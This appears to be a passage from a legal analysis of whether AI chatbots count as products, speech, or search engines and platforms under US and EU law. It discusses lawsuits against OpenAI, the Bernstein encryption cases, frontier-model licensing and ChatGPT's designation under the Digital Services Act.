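The plaintiffs have prepared for a ruling that ChatGPT is not a product. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege both strict liability and negligence over ChatGPT's design and warnings. Four of the first eight suits also rely on California's law against aiding a suicide, on the theory that breaking a criminal law can be evidence of negligence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more suits that lawyers filed on 14 October and expect to be added to the group.

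OpenAI's best local precedent is *Social Media Cases* (2023), in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court held that social media platforms are not products, but let the negligence claims continue. She said applying product law to the platforms was like fitting a "four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She thought negligence adapts better to new technology.

One of those cases, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, then went to trial. On 25 March 2026 a jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that addicted and harmed a young user. Epstein Becker Green describes this as a jury applying "product liability logic" to algorithms. The evidence was about design, but the verdict was for negligence because Kuhl had already dismissed the product claims. Meta therefore lost the case despite having won the argument over classification. Persuading a court that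 ChatGPT is a service may likewise make a plaintiff's case against a firm like OpenAI harder without ending it.

### The Florida State University shooting

Whether a chatbot is classified as a product or a service matters more when the injured person never used it. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured others. Victims and a widow have sued, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. *Mall v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), one of the suits, calls ChatGPT "a product that actively assisted and encouraged the mass shooting". The widow accuses OpenAI of defective design and of failing to warn the public, according to Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime".

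To win in negligence, a victim has to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI denied this in one of the suits in September 2026, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Victims could avoid that problem by claiming strict liability, which Florida has extended to bystanders whom a manufacturer could foresee. OpenAI contested that too in October. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that it told the court in three of the suits that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. If both arguments succeed, the victims may have few claims left.

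Both sides can cite *Garcia*. Facts about guns or a campus look like ideas within the app, which Conway would not count as a product. But the widow also complains that ChatGPT never flagged or escalated months of conversations, which looks more like a missing safety feature. The Florida State University cases are in a different federal district, whose judge does not have to follow Conway. Even if ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can argue that the gunman's crime, not a defect, caused the deaths.

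Some claims fit neither label well. Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing OpenAI over a school shooting in February 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they call ChatGPT defective, but also say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and did not tell the police. The second complaint is about how the company's staff handled a warning, and it would be just as serious if the software had worked perfectly.

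Other claims do not depend on whether an AI system is a product or a service. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, and a firm can deceive people about either a product or a service.

Congress could settle the question nationally by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous systems. It would also stop developers from using terms of service to waive users' rights under the Act. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

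### The European Union

EU legislators have mostly classified AI systems as products. IAPP describes the AI Act as centred on products, and the Act treats a high-risk AI system much as older EU laws treat a lift or a toy. Before sale, the provider must complete the conformity assessment, prepare technical documents and attach the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. After sale, national market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also polices other products, can demand documents, order corrections and have the system withdrawn. The same rules apply whether customers receive a copy or use the system over the internet. Separate rules cover general-purpose models.

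Injured people can claim damages under the EU's product liability law but not under the AI Act. For decades, it was unclear whether the liability law covered software. The original 1985 directive defined products as movable things plus electricity. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt and sued the publisher. The court held that the advice was a service and that the wrong number did not make the newspaper a defective product.

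The revised Product Liability Directive names software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Its preamble makes clear that this includes software that people use through the cloud. Several of its rules could help people harmed by chatbots:

- The harm can be psychological, if doctors recognise it as a medical condition.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.
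- If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove without excessive difficulty, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduced after the sale.

Older systems stay under the 1985 directive unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. Chatbot firms replace their models often, so many of their services will probably come under the new rules soon. The new directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

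Its preamble also states that information is not a product, much the same line Conway drew. A chatbot's bad advice could count as information, like the horseradish tip, or as evidence that the software is defective. The second reading seems more likely, because the newspaper merely printed a columnist's tip, whereas a chatbot's software generates its own answer.

Whether an AI system is classified as a product now matters more for evidence in the EU than in the US. The proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have given negligence claimants help similar to that available in product claims, through a presumption of causation and better access to evidence.

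### The case for the service label

Petruta Pirvan's article for IAPP makes the European case for calling AI a service. Strict liability suits goods that perform the same way wherever people use them. An AI system's results depend on the engineers who train it, the professionals who deploy it, the data and the setting, so it may be fairer to ask whether each engineer and professional took proper care. Pirvan cites *Veedfald* (2001), in which a defective fluid ruined a donor kidney before a transplant. The case supports the argument less than it seems to, because the Court of Justice held that product liability could apply even though a hospital had made the fluid and used it in its own treatment.

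There are better arguments for classifying chatbots as services. The firm runs the system throughout every conversation and can monitor it or cut it off, which is more like an adviser's continuing relationship with a client than a sale. Each user gets a different conversation, so it is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects. Strict liability for wrong answers might also lead firms to refuse all health questions, including those that their systems answer well. Classification as a service can still bring demanding obligations. Epstein Becker Green suggests that an AI tool that does a profession's work may take on some of that profession's liabilities.

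SCOCAblog replies, writing about social media, that personalised output doesn't make a personalised service. Every user gets the same software, just as every buyer of a hammer gets the same tool, whatever they build with it. No employee exercises judgement for a particular customer. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot's memory, age checks and notifications, which work the same way whatever the conversation is about, but less so for an individual answer, because answers are what users come for.

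Sycophancy falls between an idea and a design setting. Users experience it as words, but a developer can measure it across thousands of test conversations and train the model to show more or less of it. That makes it look more like a design setting, and a court that classifies feature by feature could reasonably treat it as part of the product.

### Applying the test to the sample assistant

If the sample assistant tells a user the wrong dose of a drug and the user is hurt, a US claim about that one answer would resemble the mushroom case, so the user would probably have to prove negligence. The user would do better to show a pattern, such as the assistant routinely stating doses without checking the patient's age or weight. That could be a design defect under *Garcia*, whereas under Kuhl's approach the assistant would be a service and the same evidence would help prove negligence.

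The developer's position changes when it sells a hospital access to the model. If the hospital's triage tool harms a patient, the patient might sue the developer as the maker of a component. A developer that offers every customer the same access has a better defence than Google had, because Garcia alleged that Google was closely involved in building one particular product. That defence is much weaker if the developer's engineers help the hospital adapt the model for triage. Medical negligence rules would normally govern the hospital's care of the patient.

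In the EU, the public assistant is software and therefore a product under the new directive, even though it runs on the developer's servers. The main dispute would be whether the wrong dose was a defect or mere information. The AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses, so the hospital's tool would need a conformity assessment, and a market surveillance authority could have it withdrawn. The public assistant would not become high-risk just because people ask it about their symptoms.

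## Speech

Unlike the other categories, speech limits what every regulator may do about a chatbot and gives none of them power over it. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and it binds legislatures, agencies and courts that award damages. Developers therefore use it as a defence when another category exposes them to a claim. OpenAI has raised it in one of the suits over the Florida State University shooting. A victim's widow replied that it cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

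Congress could bring tobacco under the FDA by passing a statute, but no legislature can remove speech from First Amendment protection by calling it something else. Colorado banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) it defended the ban before the Supreme Court as a regulation of treatment. Kaley Chiles, the counsellor who sued, only talks with her clients. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to her, regulates speech, whatever the state calls it.

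### Levels of scrutiny

Judges allow some rules about speech, but how much justification they demand (the level of scrutiny) depends largely on whether the rule is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based rule applies because of what someone says, while a content-neutral rule limits when, where or how people speak, whatever their message. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a state ban on cannabis images in public service announcements, which is content-based. A ban on all public service announcements on television after 10 p.m. would be content-neutral.

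| Kind of rule | Hypothetical rule for a chatbot | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint-based | It may praise a vaccine but not criticise it | Almost nothing is enough |
| Content-based | It may not discuss elections | Strict scrutiny: the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than it must |
| Content-neutral | It may not send notifications at night | Intermediate scrutiny: the rule substantially helps an important interest |
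| Limit on commercial speech | Its maker may not advertise it to children | The *Central Hudson* test: the rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Duty to disclose facts in commercial speech | Its maker must say when the training data ends | The *Zauderer* test: the facts are uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny, so the level of scrutiny a court applies often decides the case. Laws covering some long-standing exceptions to speech protection, including fraud and defamation, are usually exempt from it. So are many laws that regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally.

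### The encryption dispute

The US government has already tried to license software as something other than speech. In the early 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, because foreign armies, terrorists and drug traffickers could use it to hide messages from US intelligence.

As the Ninth Circuit recounts in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper and two programs, and later in English instructions for writing such a program. When he asked whether he could publish, the State Department replied that he needed a licence to export any of these, even the paper. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that the paper was not subject to export controls. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source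 Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that courts almost never reviewed export decisions, so a constitutional claim was about the only way to challenge one in court.

In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled that source code is speech. Later that year she held that the munitions rules were a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. Around the same time, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which regulates ordinary exports. The law no longer treated this encryption as a weapon, but Commerce still required a licence. Patel struck down the new rules too, in August 1997, and then suspended her order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The rules were therefore still open to First Amendment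 challenge after the category and the regulator changed.

The Commerce Department's rules required a licence to export source code on a floppy disk, but not to export the same code in print. Posting code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep it from reaching other countries.

On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read. A computer cannot use it until another program has translated it into object code, the machine's own instructions. The court then found three faults in the licensing scheme:

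- It burdened scientific expression before publication.
- Officials could refuse any export that might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which hardly limited them at all.
- Applicants had little procedural protection. Commerce had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, but the president had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision.

The majority was fragile because Judge Bright, who supplied its second vote, saw merit in the dissenting judge's view that source code is often not expressive and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case, as Internet Library reports. Less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the appeal. It did so in a short order of 30 September, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999).

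That rehearing never took place, because Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000. Companies could now export retail products with encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. Anyone who sent the department a copy or the web address could post publicly available source code without a review.

Companies had lobbied for years for the right to export strong encryption, which foreign rivals could sell while American firms shipped weakened versions abroad. A majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. Commercial pressure probably explains the new freedom for retail products, since firms usually ship these as object code and Bernstein's suit was about source code. The move to Commerce also seems to have been commercially motivated, because the White House announced it in October 1996, before Patel had struck down any rule,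 as part of a package that let firms export somewhat stronger products.

The lawsuit probably did more for source code. The January 2000 exemption covers almost exactly what Bernstein had sued to do, and the government faced an appeal it might lose. But he didn't win a lasting precedent. In 2003 a judge dismissed what remained of the case because the government was not threatening to enforce the new rules against him.

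### Code that expresses and functions

Two other appeals courts did leave precedents. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. It also said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back so the trial judge could consider the relaxed export rules.

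In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who ran a magazine for hackers, for posting a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting the program. The court treated the restriction as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny because the copyright statute targeted the program's capacity to make a computer unlock a disc, not the information it conveyed to human readers. The year before, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, the same court had refused to protect trading software that gave users buy and sell instructions.

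After *Corley*, a developer who proves that code is speech can still lose the case. According to Mark and Scher, courts have since upheld many restrictions on software as content-neutral. For example, a trial court let prosecutors charge an engineer with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, although he argued that code is speech.

Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers use to train and run models, because engineers write and discuss them, but that it probably does not protect the weights. They argue that weights resemble object code because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one and the numbers serve to instruct a machine. They read *Bernstein* as having refused protection to object code, but the Ninth Circuit mostly confined its opinion to source code, and the court in *Corley* was more willing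 to treat programs as speech than their argument allows. Their conclusion about weights is plausible but far from certain. They acknowledge the objection that a language model's function is to produce language, so restricting what the weights can do may also restrict what the model can tell people.

### The arguments over chatbot output

*Garcia* left open whether a chatbot's answers are speech, and the question is still unsettled. It may matter more than whether a chatbot is a product. Plaintiffs who fail to show that a chatbot is a product can usually still sue for negligence, but *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that First Amendment protection would probably defeat most negligence claims too. The exception would be a plaintiff who could show incitement to violence, which is very hard to do.

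Some defenders of chatbots treat the developer as an author. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that *Romeo and Juliet* makes teenage suicide romantic. He thinks people should be free to create works without fearing how a jury will judge the works' effect on a tiny fraction of the audience. There is some precedent for treating a program's output as its maker's opinion. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal court protected Google's ranking of websites on that basis (Figueroa, *The Mutations of Machine Speech*, 2026).

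Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, answers that a developer sets rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own". Both Volokh and Bergman seem partly right. Developers decide which requests a model should refuse and what tone it should take, and a law dictating a model's political slant would interfere with choices people at the company made. But a single sentence that nobody there planned or read is much harder to attribute to an author. A firm that claims its chatbot's answers as its own speech will also find it harder to disown one that defames someone.

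Users have a right to receive information even if it has no identifiable author. Character Technologies relied on this right in *Garcia*, and the judge let the company assert it on its users' behalf. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad, basing its decision on the recipients' rights. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that because the Court protected interactive video games in 2011, it should not matter that a user's prompts shape the answers. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot output had no protection, the government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders.

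Branum's example is hard to answer because such a law would target what people may read, and it would be just as troubling if no human had written the words. Mark and Scher object that a listener doesn't turn the crash of a falling tree into speech, but a chatbot's sentence, unlike a crash, has a meaning to understand. The right to receive doesn't make every chatbot answer lawful. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, notes that speech can still be incitement or a threat, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide.

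Garcia's lawyers argued that words are not speech unless a human intends to communicate something. According to *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025), they cited *Texas v. Johnson*, the flag-burning case, whose test is whether someone meant to convey a message. They also cited an appeals court's refusal in the 1980s to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had objected to paying for a business licence. Character Technologies replied that the court discussed the cat in three sentences of a humorous footnote, and that nobody in that case had claimed a listener's rights.

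The reply about the cat is persuasive. The flag-burning test is also a poor fit, because courts use it to decide when conduct counts as expression, and a chatbot produces words. The lawyers' argument works better against a claim that the chatbot itself has rights. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI systems are objects rather than holders of rights wherever the law has addressed the question. But the developers in these cases are claiming rights for themselves and their users.

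Other plaintiffs, including the Florida widow, say they object to a chatbot's conduct, not its message. *Corley* supports them where the software acts without a person in between. An AI system that deletes a file or places an order acts directly, as Corley's program did, and a rule about those actions should receive intermediate scrutiny at most. A rule requiring an age check also has little to do with any message. But if the harm comes from a person reading an answer and believing it, *Chiles* makes the conduct label much less useful, because the justices looked at what triggered the law in Chiles's case, which was her words.

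Courts seem most likely to protect chatbot answers from rules about their message and to mostly allow rules about function. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly argues that the First Amendment may cover some AI output but not all. Sycophancy would remain a difficult case because, even if it is a design setting, a rule against flattery restricts what the chatbot may say.

### A licence before release

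A law that required a government licence before anyone released a frontier model would be the most vulnerable of the rules considered here to a free-speech challenge, since judges distrust prior restraints more than later punishment. The classic kind of prior restraint, according to Mark and Scher, is an order not to publish something, which the government can defend only by showing that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government could not show this for the Pentagon Papers in 1971. In 1979 it persuaded a trial judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A law that made AI research secret would face the same test, and Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks would meet it.

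A licensing scheme is an administrative prior restraint, and courts allow it if the procedure is fair. Officials need clear standards and must decide promptly, and an applicant must be able to go to court, where the government has to justify a refusal. Courts require less of a content-neutral scheme, but officials still need adequate standards. Although the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, the opinion is a useful guide to what would fail. Its objection to unlimited discretion came from a 1988 Supreme Court case about permits for newspaper vending machines, and that case is still good law. A statute that let an official refuse any model "contrary to the public interest" would have the same flaw.

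It's less clear whether a licence that depended on safety tests would be content-neutral. Mark and Scher argue that tests for scheming or power-seeking are about a model's conduct. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon has to examine the text it produces, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. The government could then cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid even teaching designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent. That precedent fits biological weapons quite well, but it fits loss of control over an AI system less well because a judge may find the danger too abstract.

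Congress could also require a licence for training a model instead of releasing it, based on the amount of computation used. Using a lot of computing power expresses nothing in particular, so this rule would be further from regulating speech. A court could still strike it down, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But a training licence with measurable standards, a deadline and access to a court seems much easier to defend than a vague power to block publication.

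### A duty to disclose tests

A duty to publish test results compels a developer to speak rather than restricting its speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such a duty because it dictates content, unless the disclosure is commercial speech. The leading AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train a public generative AI system, including the datasets' sources, their size and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compels speech.

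On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market, for example by checking whether a model was trained on medical data. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

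xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, argues there for relaxed review of laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision by the end of the year.

Test results raise a further problem because some are facts and others are judgements. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children. The court reasoned that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. But in 2019 it had upheld a city's requirement that phone shops tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation. A duty to publish a model's score on a named test therefore looks fairly safe from legal challenge. A duty to write an assessment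 of whether the model could cause a catastrophe would be riskier. California's frontier-model law, which requires public disclosures about risk assessment, may require both kinds of statement.

A warning written by the state is even more open to challenge on speech grounds. In November 2026 NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued New York over a law that makes websites display such warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes the law as forcing websites to speak for the state.

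### A ban on posing as a doctor

A law against chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors regulates content, since it applies because of what the chatbot writes, but it should be the easiest of the rules here to defend. Fraud is one of the long-standing exceptions. The Supreme Court also observed in *Chiles* that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a professional's qualifications and not with opinions, and a false claim to hold a licence is about qualifications.

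The state still has to draft the ban carefully, because the First Amendment protects some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A ban on claims likely to mislead someone seeking medical help is much closer to a ban on fraud. A ban on every character presented as a doctor would also cover fiction, and Character.AI would have a good argument that its users know they are role-playing.

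A rule about the advice itself is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Justice Jackson, dissenting in *Chiles*, warned that the decision threatens many licensing and malpractice rules for treatment that consists of talk, according to *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment*. The majority answered that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves more room for speech than a ban does. Colorado's law was also unusual because it allowed one viewpoint and forbade the other. A state that barred all unlicensed chatbots from offering therapy would avoid favoring a viewpoint, but after *Chiles* it couldn't count on a court to treat therapy as conduct rather than speech.

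### Applying the test to the sample assistant

A state law forbidding the sample assistant to discuss investments would be content-based and would probably be struck down. A requirement to check users' ages before opening an account would be more likely to survive a challenge. If the assistant falsely told a user that it was a licensed physician, the state could probably punish the developer, but a penalty for the medical information that followed would be harder to defend. In a suit for damages over a wrong dose, the court would have to decide whether the answer was speech at all.

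The hospital's triage tool is further from speech. If it automatically moves patients within a queue, it resembles the program in *Corley*, because software acts on its output before a person considers it. If a nurse reads its recommendation and then decides, the developer has a somewhat better argument that the output is speech, though a rule about the tool's accuracy would still have little to do with any message.

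California could require the developer to publish its test scores, and Congress could require a licence for the next model if it set clear standards and allowed appeals. Requiring a licence to publish the existing weights would be harder to justify if the only reason for refusing one was what the model might tell people.

The speech label would help the developer much less in the EU. EU law also protects freedom of expression, but balances it against other rights, such as privacy. Figueroa contrasts the American treatment of search results as opinion with *Google Spain* (2014). In that case, the EU's Court of Justice treated search results as the processing of personal data, so people can have some links about themselves removed. Calling the assistant's answers speech would therefore probably not remove its duties under the Digital Services Act.

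## Search engine or online platform

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on very large search engines and very large online platforms, so a chatbot has to fit one of those definitions before the duties apply. The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first generative AI service in this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

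### The definitions and the threshold

The Act covers intermediary services, which are broadly services that carry or store information for other people. There are three kinds. A mere conduit, such as an internet provider, only transmits information. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores information provided by its users at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes that information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, as Reddit does and a private messaging service does not.

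Article 3(j), which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces, defines an online search engine by four elements:

- It is an intermediary service.
- Users can enter a query on any subject, as a keyword, a phrase, a voice request or some other input.
- It uses the query to search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language.
- It returns results "in any format" that contains related information.

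A service counts as "very large" at 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) explains that services must publish their user counts every six months, and that the threshold depends only on reach. The Commission therefore doesn't have to show that a particular service has harmed anyone.

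### Ten months above the threshold

The monthly average of EU users of ChatGPT's search feature rose from 11.2 million to 41.3 million, just under the threshold, in the six months to March 2025, Search Engine Land reported. The average was 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025 and 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026. The Commission listed the 159.1 million figure when it made the designation. That was more than Microsoft's Bing, at 119 million, and well below Google Search, at 364 million, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT search has since reached 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

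The Commission can move much faster than it did with ChatGPT. The clothing site Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it a very large online platform two months later. Shein let outside sellers offer goods on its site, so there was little doubt that it was an online platform. ChatGPT's category was less clear, and a user count matters only for a service that fits one of the definitions. For example, a streaming service that shows only its own films could not be designated even if it had 200 million users.

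Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, hoped to finish assessing ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026 (Stieffatre, 2026, *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*). But the Commission was still working on the assessment in late April (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). A spokesman had said that language models needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis", The News reported.

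The delay is a little surprising, because OpenAI's transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general duties for search engines since 2024 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Politics may have played some part. The US was preparing a trade investigation over EU technology rules, and Verfassungsblog noted that the Commission, as a political body, can adjust the pace of its cases to suit diplomacy.

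### The competing readings

The case for calling ChatGPT a search engine relies on the words "in any format", since a written answer is a format and the definition doesn't require a list of links. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also supports it, describing a search engine provided through a chatbot that searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results with its existing knowledge. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that gaps in coverage shouldn't disqualify ChatGPT. Some websites opt out of its search, but Google's coverage is also incomplete, with only about 400 billion documents indexed out of trillions.

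It is harder to show that ChatGPT is an intermediary. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model is not a hosting service, because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT stores users' prompts, and that users implicitly ask for this when they expect to continue a conversation later. That reasoning may be too broad, since it would make almost any website with user accounts a hosting service. A simpler answer is that Google Search doesn't fit the three kinds of intermediary well either, yet EU legislators plainly meant to cover it. Google passes on other people's pages while ChatGPT writes its own answers, but Google now puts AI-written summaries above its links, so the difference is shrinking.

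ChatGPT also has features that resemble an online platform. Paying users can build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and files, and list them for any registered user to find. Lorente and Gardhouse think this meets the definition of a platform. Ordinary prompts don't, because nobody else can see them, and neither do conversations shared by link, because they don't appear in any public directory. A single public feature can be enough for a designation. In January 2026 the Commission designated WhatsApp because Channels, its broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users. But the number of custom GPT users is unknown, so the Commission would have had trouble showing that it passes the threshold.

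The platform label would have brought extra duties. Online platforms must label advertisements and handle complaints from users whose content they remove, and they may not target advertisements at minors by profiling them. PPC Land lists the ban on profiling minors among the rules that matter for ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, which were all designated on the same day. Under the Act, however, the ban applies to online platforms, so it clearly binds Reddit and Roblox but not a service that is only a search engine.

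Lorente and Gardhouse call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and online platform, and want OpenAI to assess the risks of both functions once the service is very large.

The Commission itself read the Act much more narrowly. In October 2025, according to Stieffatre, it indicated that large AI models could fall under the Act if a firm had built them into an already designated service. This reading works well for Grok inside X, or for the AI summaries in Google Search. It doesn't work for ChatGPT, because it treats an application as if it were only a model. It would exempt the most popular chatbot because no older service contains it, even though ChatGPT has its own users and searches the web for them.

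### What the Commission chose

The European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The Commission seems to use "hybrid" differently from Lorente and Gardhouse. Its press release doesn't call ChatGPT a platform or mention custom GPTs. The Commission treats ChatGPT as a mixture of search, which the Act covers, and other functions, which the Act may not cover.

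A court ruling gave the Commission some support for designating a service that only partly fits a legal category. Zalando, a German fashion site, sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' part makes it a platform. Zalando challenged its designation, but the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025. ChatGPT similarly combines text it generates with material from the web. The comparison isn't exact, because a shopper can see who is selling a coat more easily than a reader can see which parts of an answer came from a website.

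ChatGPT can also answer from its parameters alone, without searching, and the Commission's announcement doesn't settle whether this use is covered. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it should count as search because a trained model holds much of the internet in compressed form and retrieves it on request. That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires searches of websites. An encyclopaedia app also answers questions from stored text, but it is not usually called a search engine.

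A better argument for covering plain chat is that the Act requires providers of very large search engines to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think that plain chat could be one. The designation refers simply to "ChatGPT", as Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* observes, but Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with the designation of Snapchat, which rested on the app's social network and not on its messages.

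Their argument fits ChatGPT quite well, because the software decides prompt by prompt whether to search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that 46% of queries lead to a search. It would be odd if OpenAI had to consider the risks of a reply about suicide only when ChatGPT had searched the web first. But if everything that shares a model with a search engine is a related system, the definition of a search engine no longer excludes much. The question matters because long personal conversations, like those in the San Francisco lawsuits, often need no web search.

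Even if plain chat is not covered, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the risk assessment to extend to parts of the model's design, including the training data and how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

### What changes for OpenAI

The European Commission gives OpenAI four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land instead puts the deadline at the end of December, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) puts it at the end of November. Four months from 31 August would end on 31 December, so the Commission's date may allow for a slightly later notification. The November date doesn't fit a four-month period.

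The European Ombudsman summarises the core duties as assessing risks, reducing them and undergoing a yearly audit. Several duties are awkward to apply to a chatbot.

| Duty | What OpenAI must do | Difficulty with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess and reduce risks to minors, health, elections, public security and fundamental rights, and from illegal content | Plain chat may or may not count |
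| Independent audit | Have outsiders check its compliance every year, and publish their report | The same question can get different answers |
| Researcher access | Give vetted researchers data on these risks, and let others study public data | Most conversations are private |
| Advertising repository | Publish each advertisement, who placed it and how they targeted it, and keep the record for a year after it last ran | An advertisement may appear inside a generated answer |
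| Choice of recommender | Offer a version of any recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling | It is unclear when a personalised answer is a recommendation |

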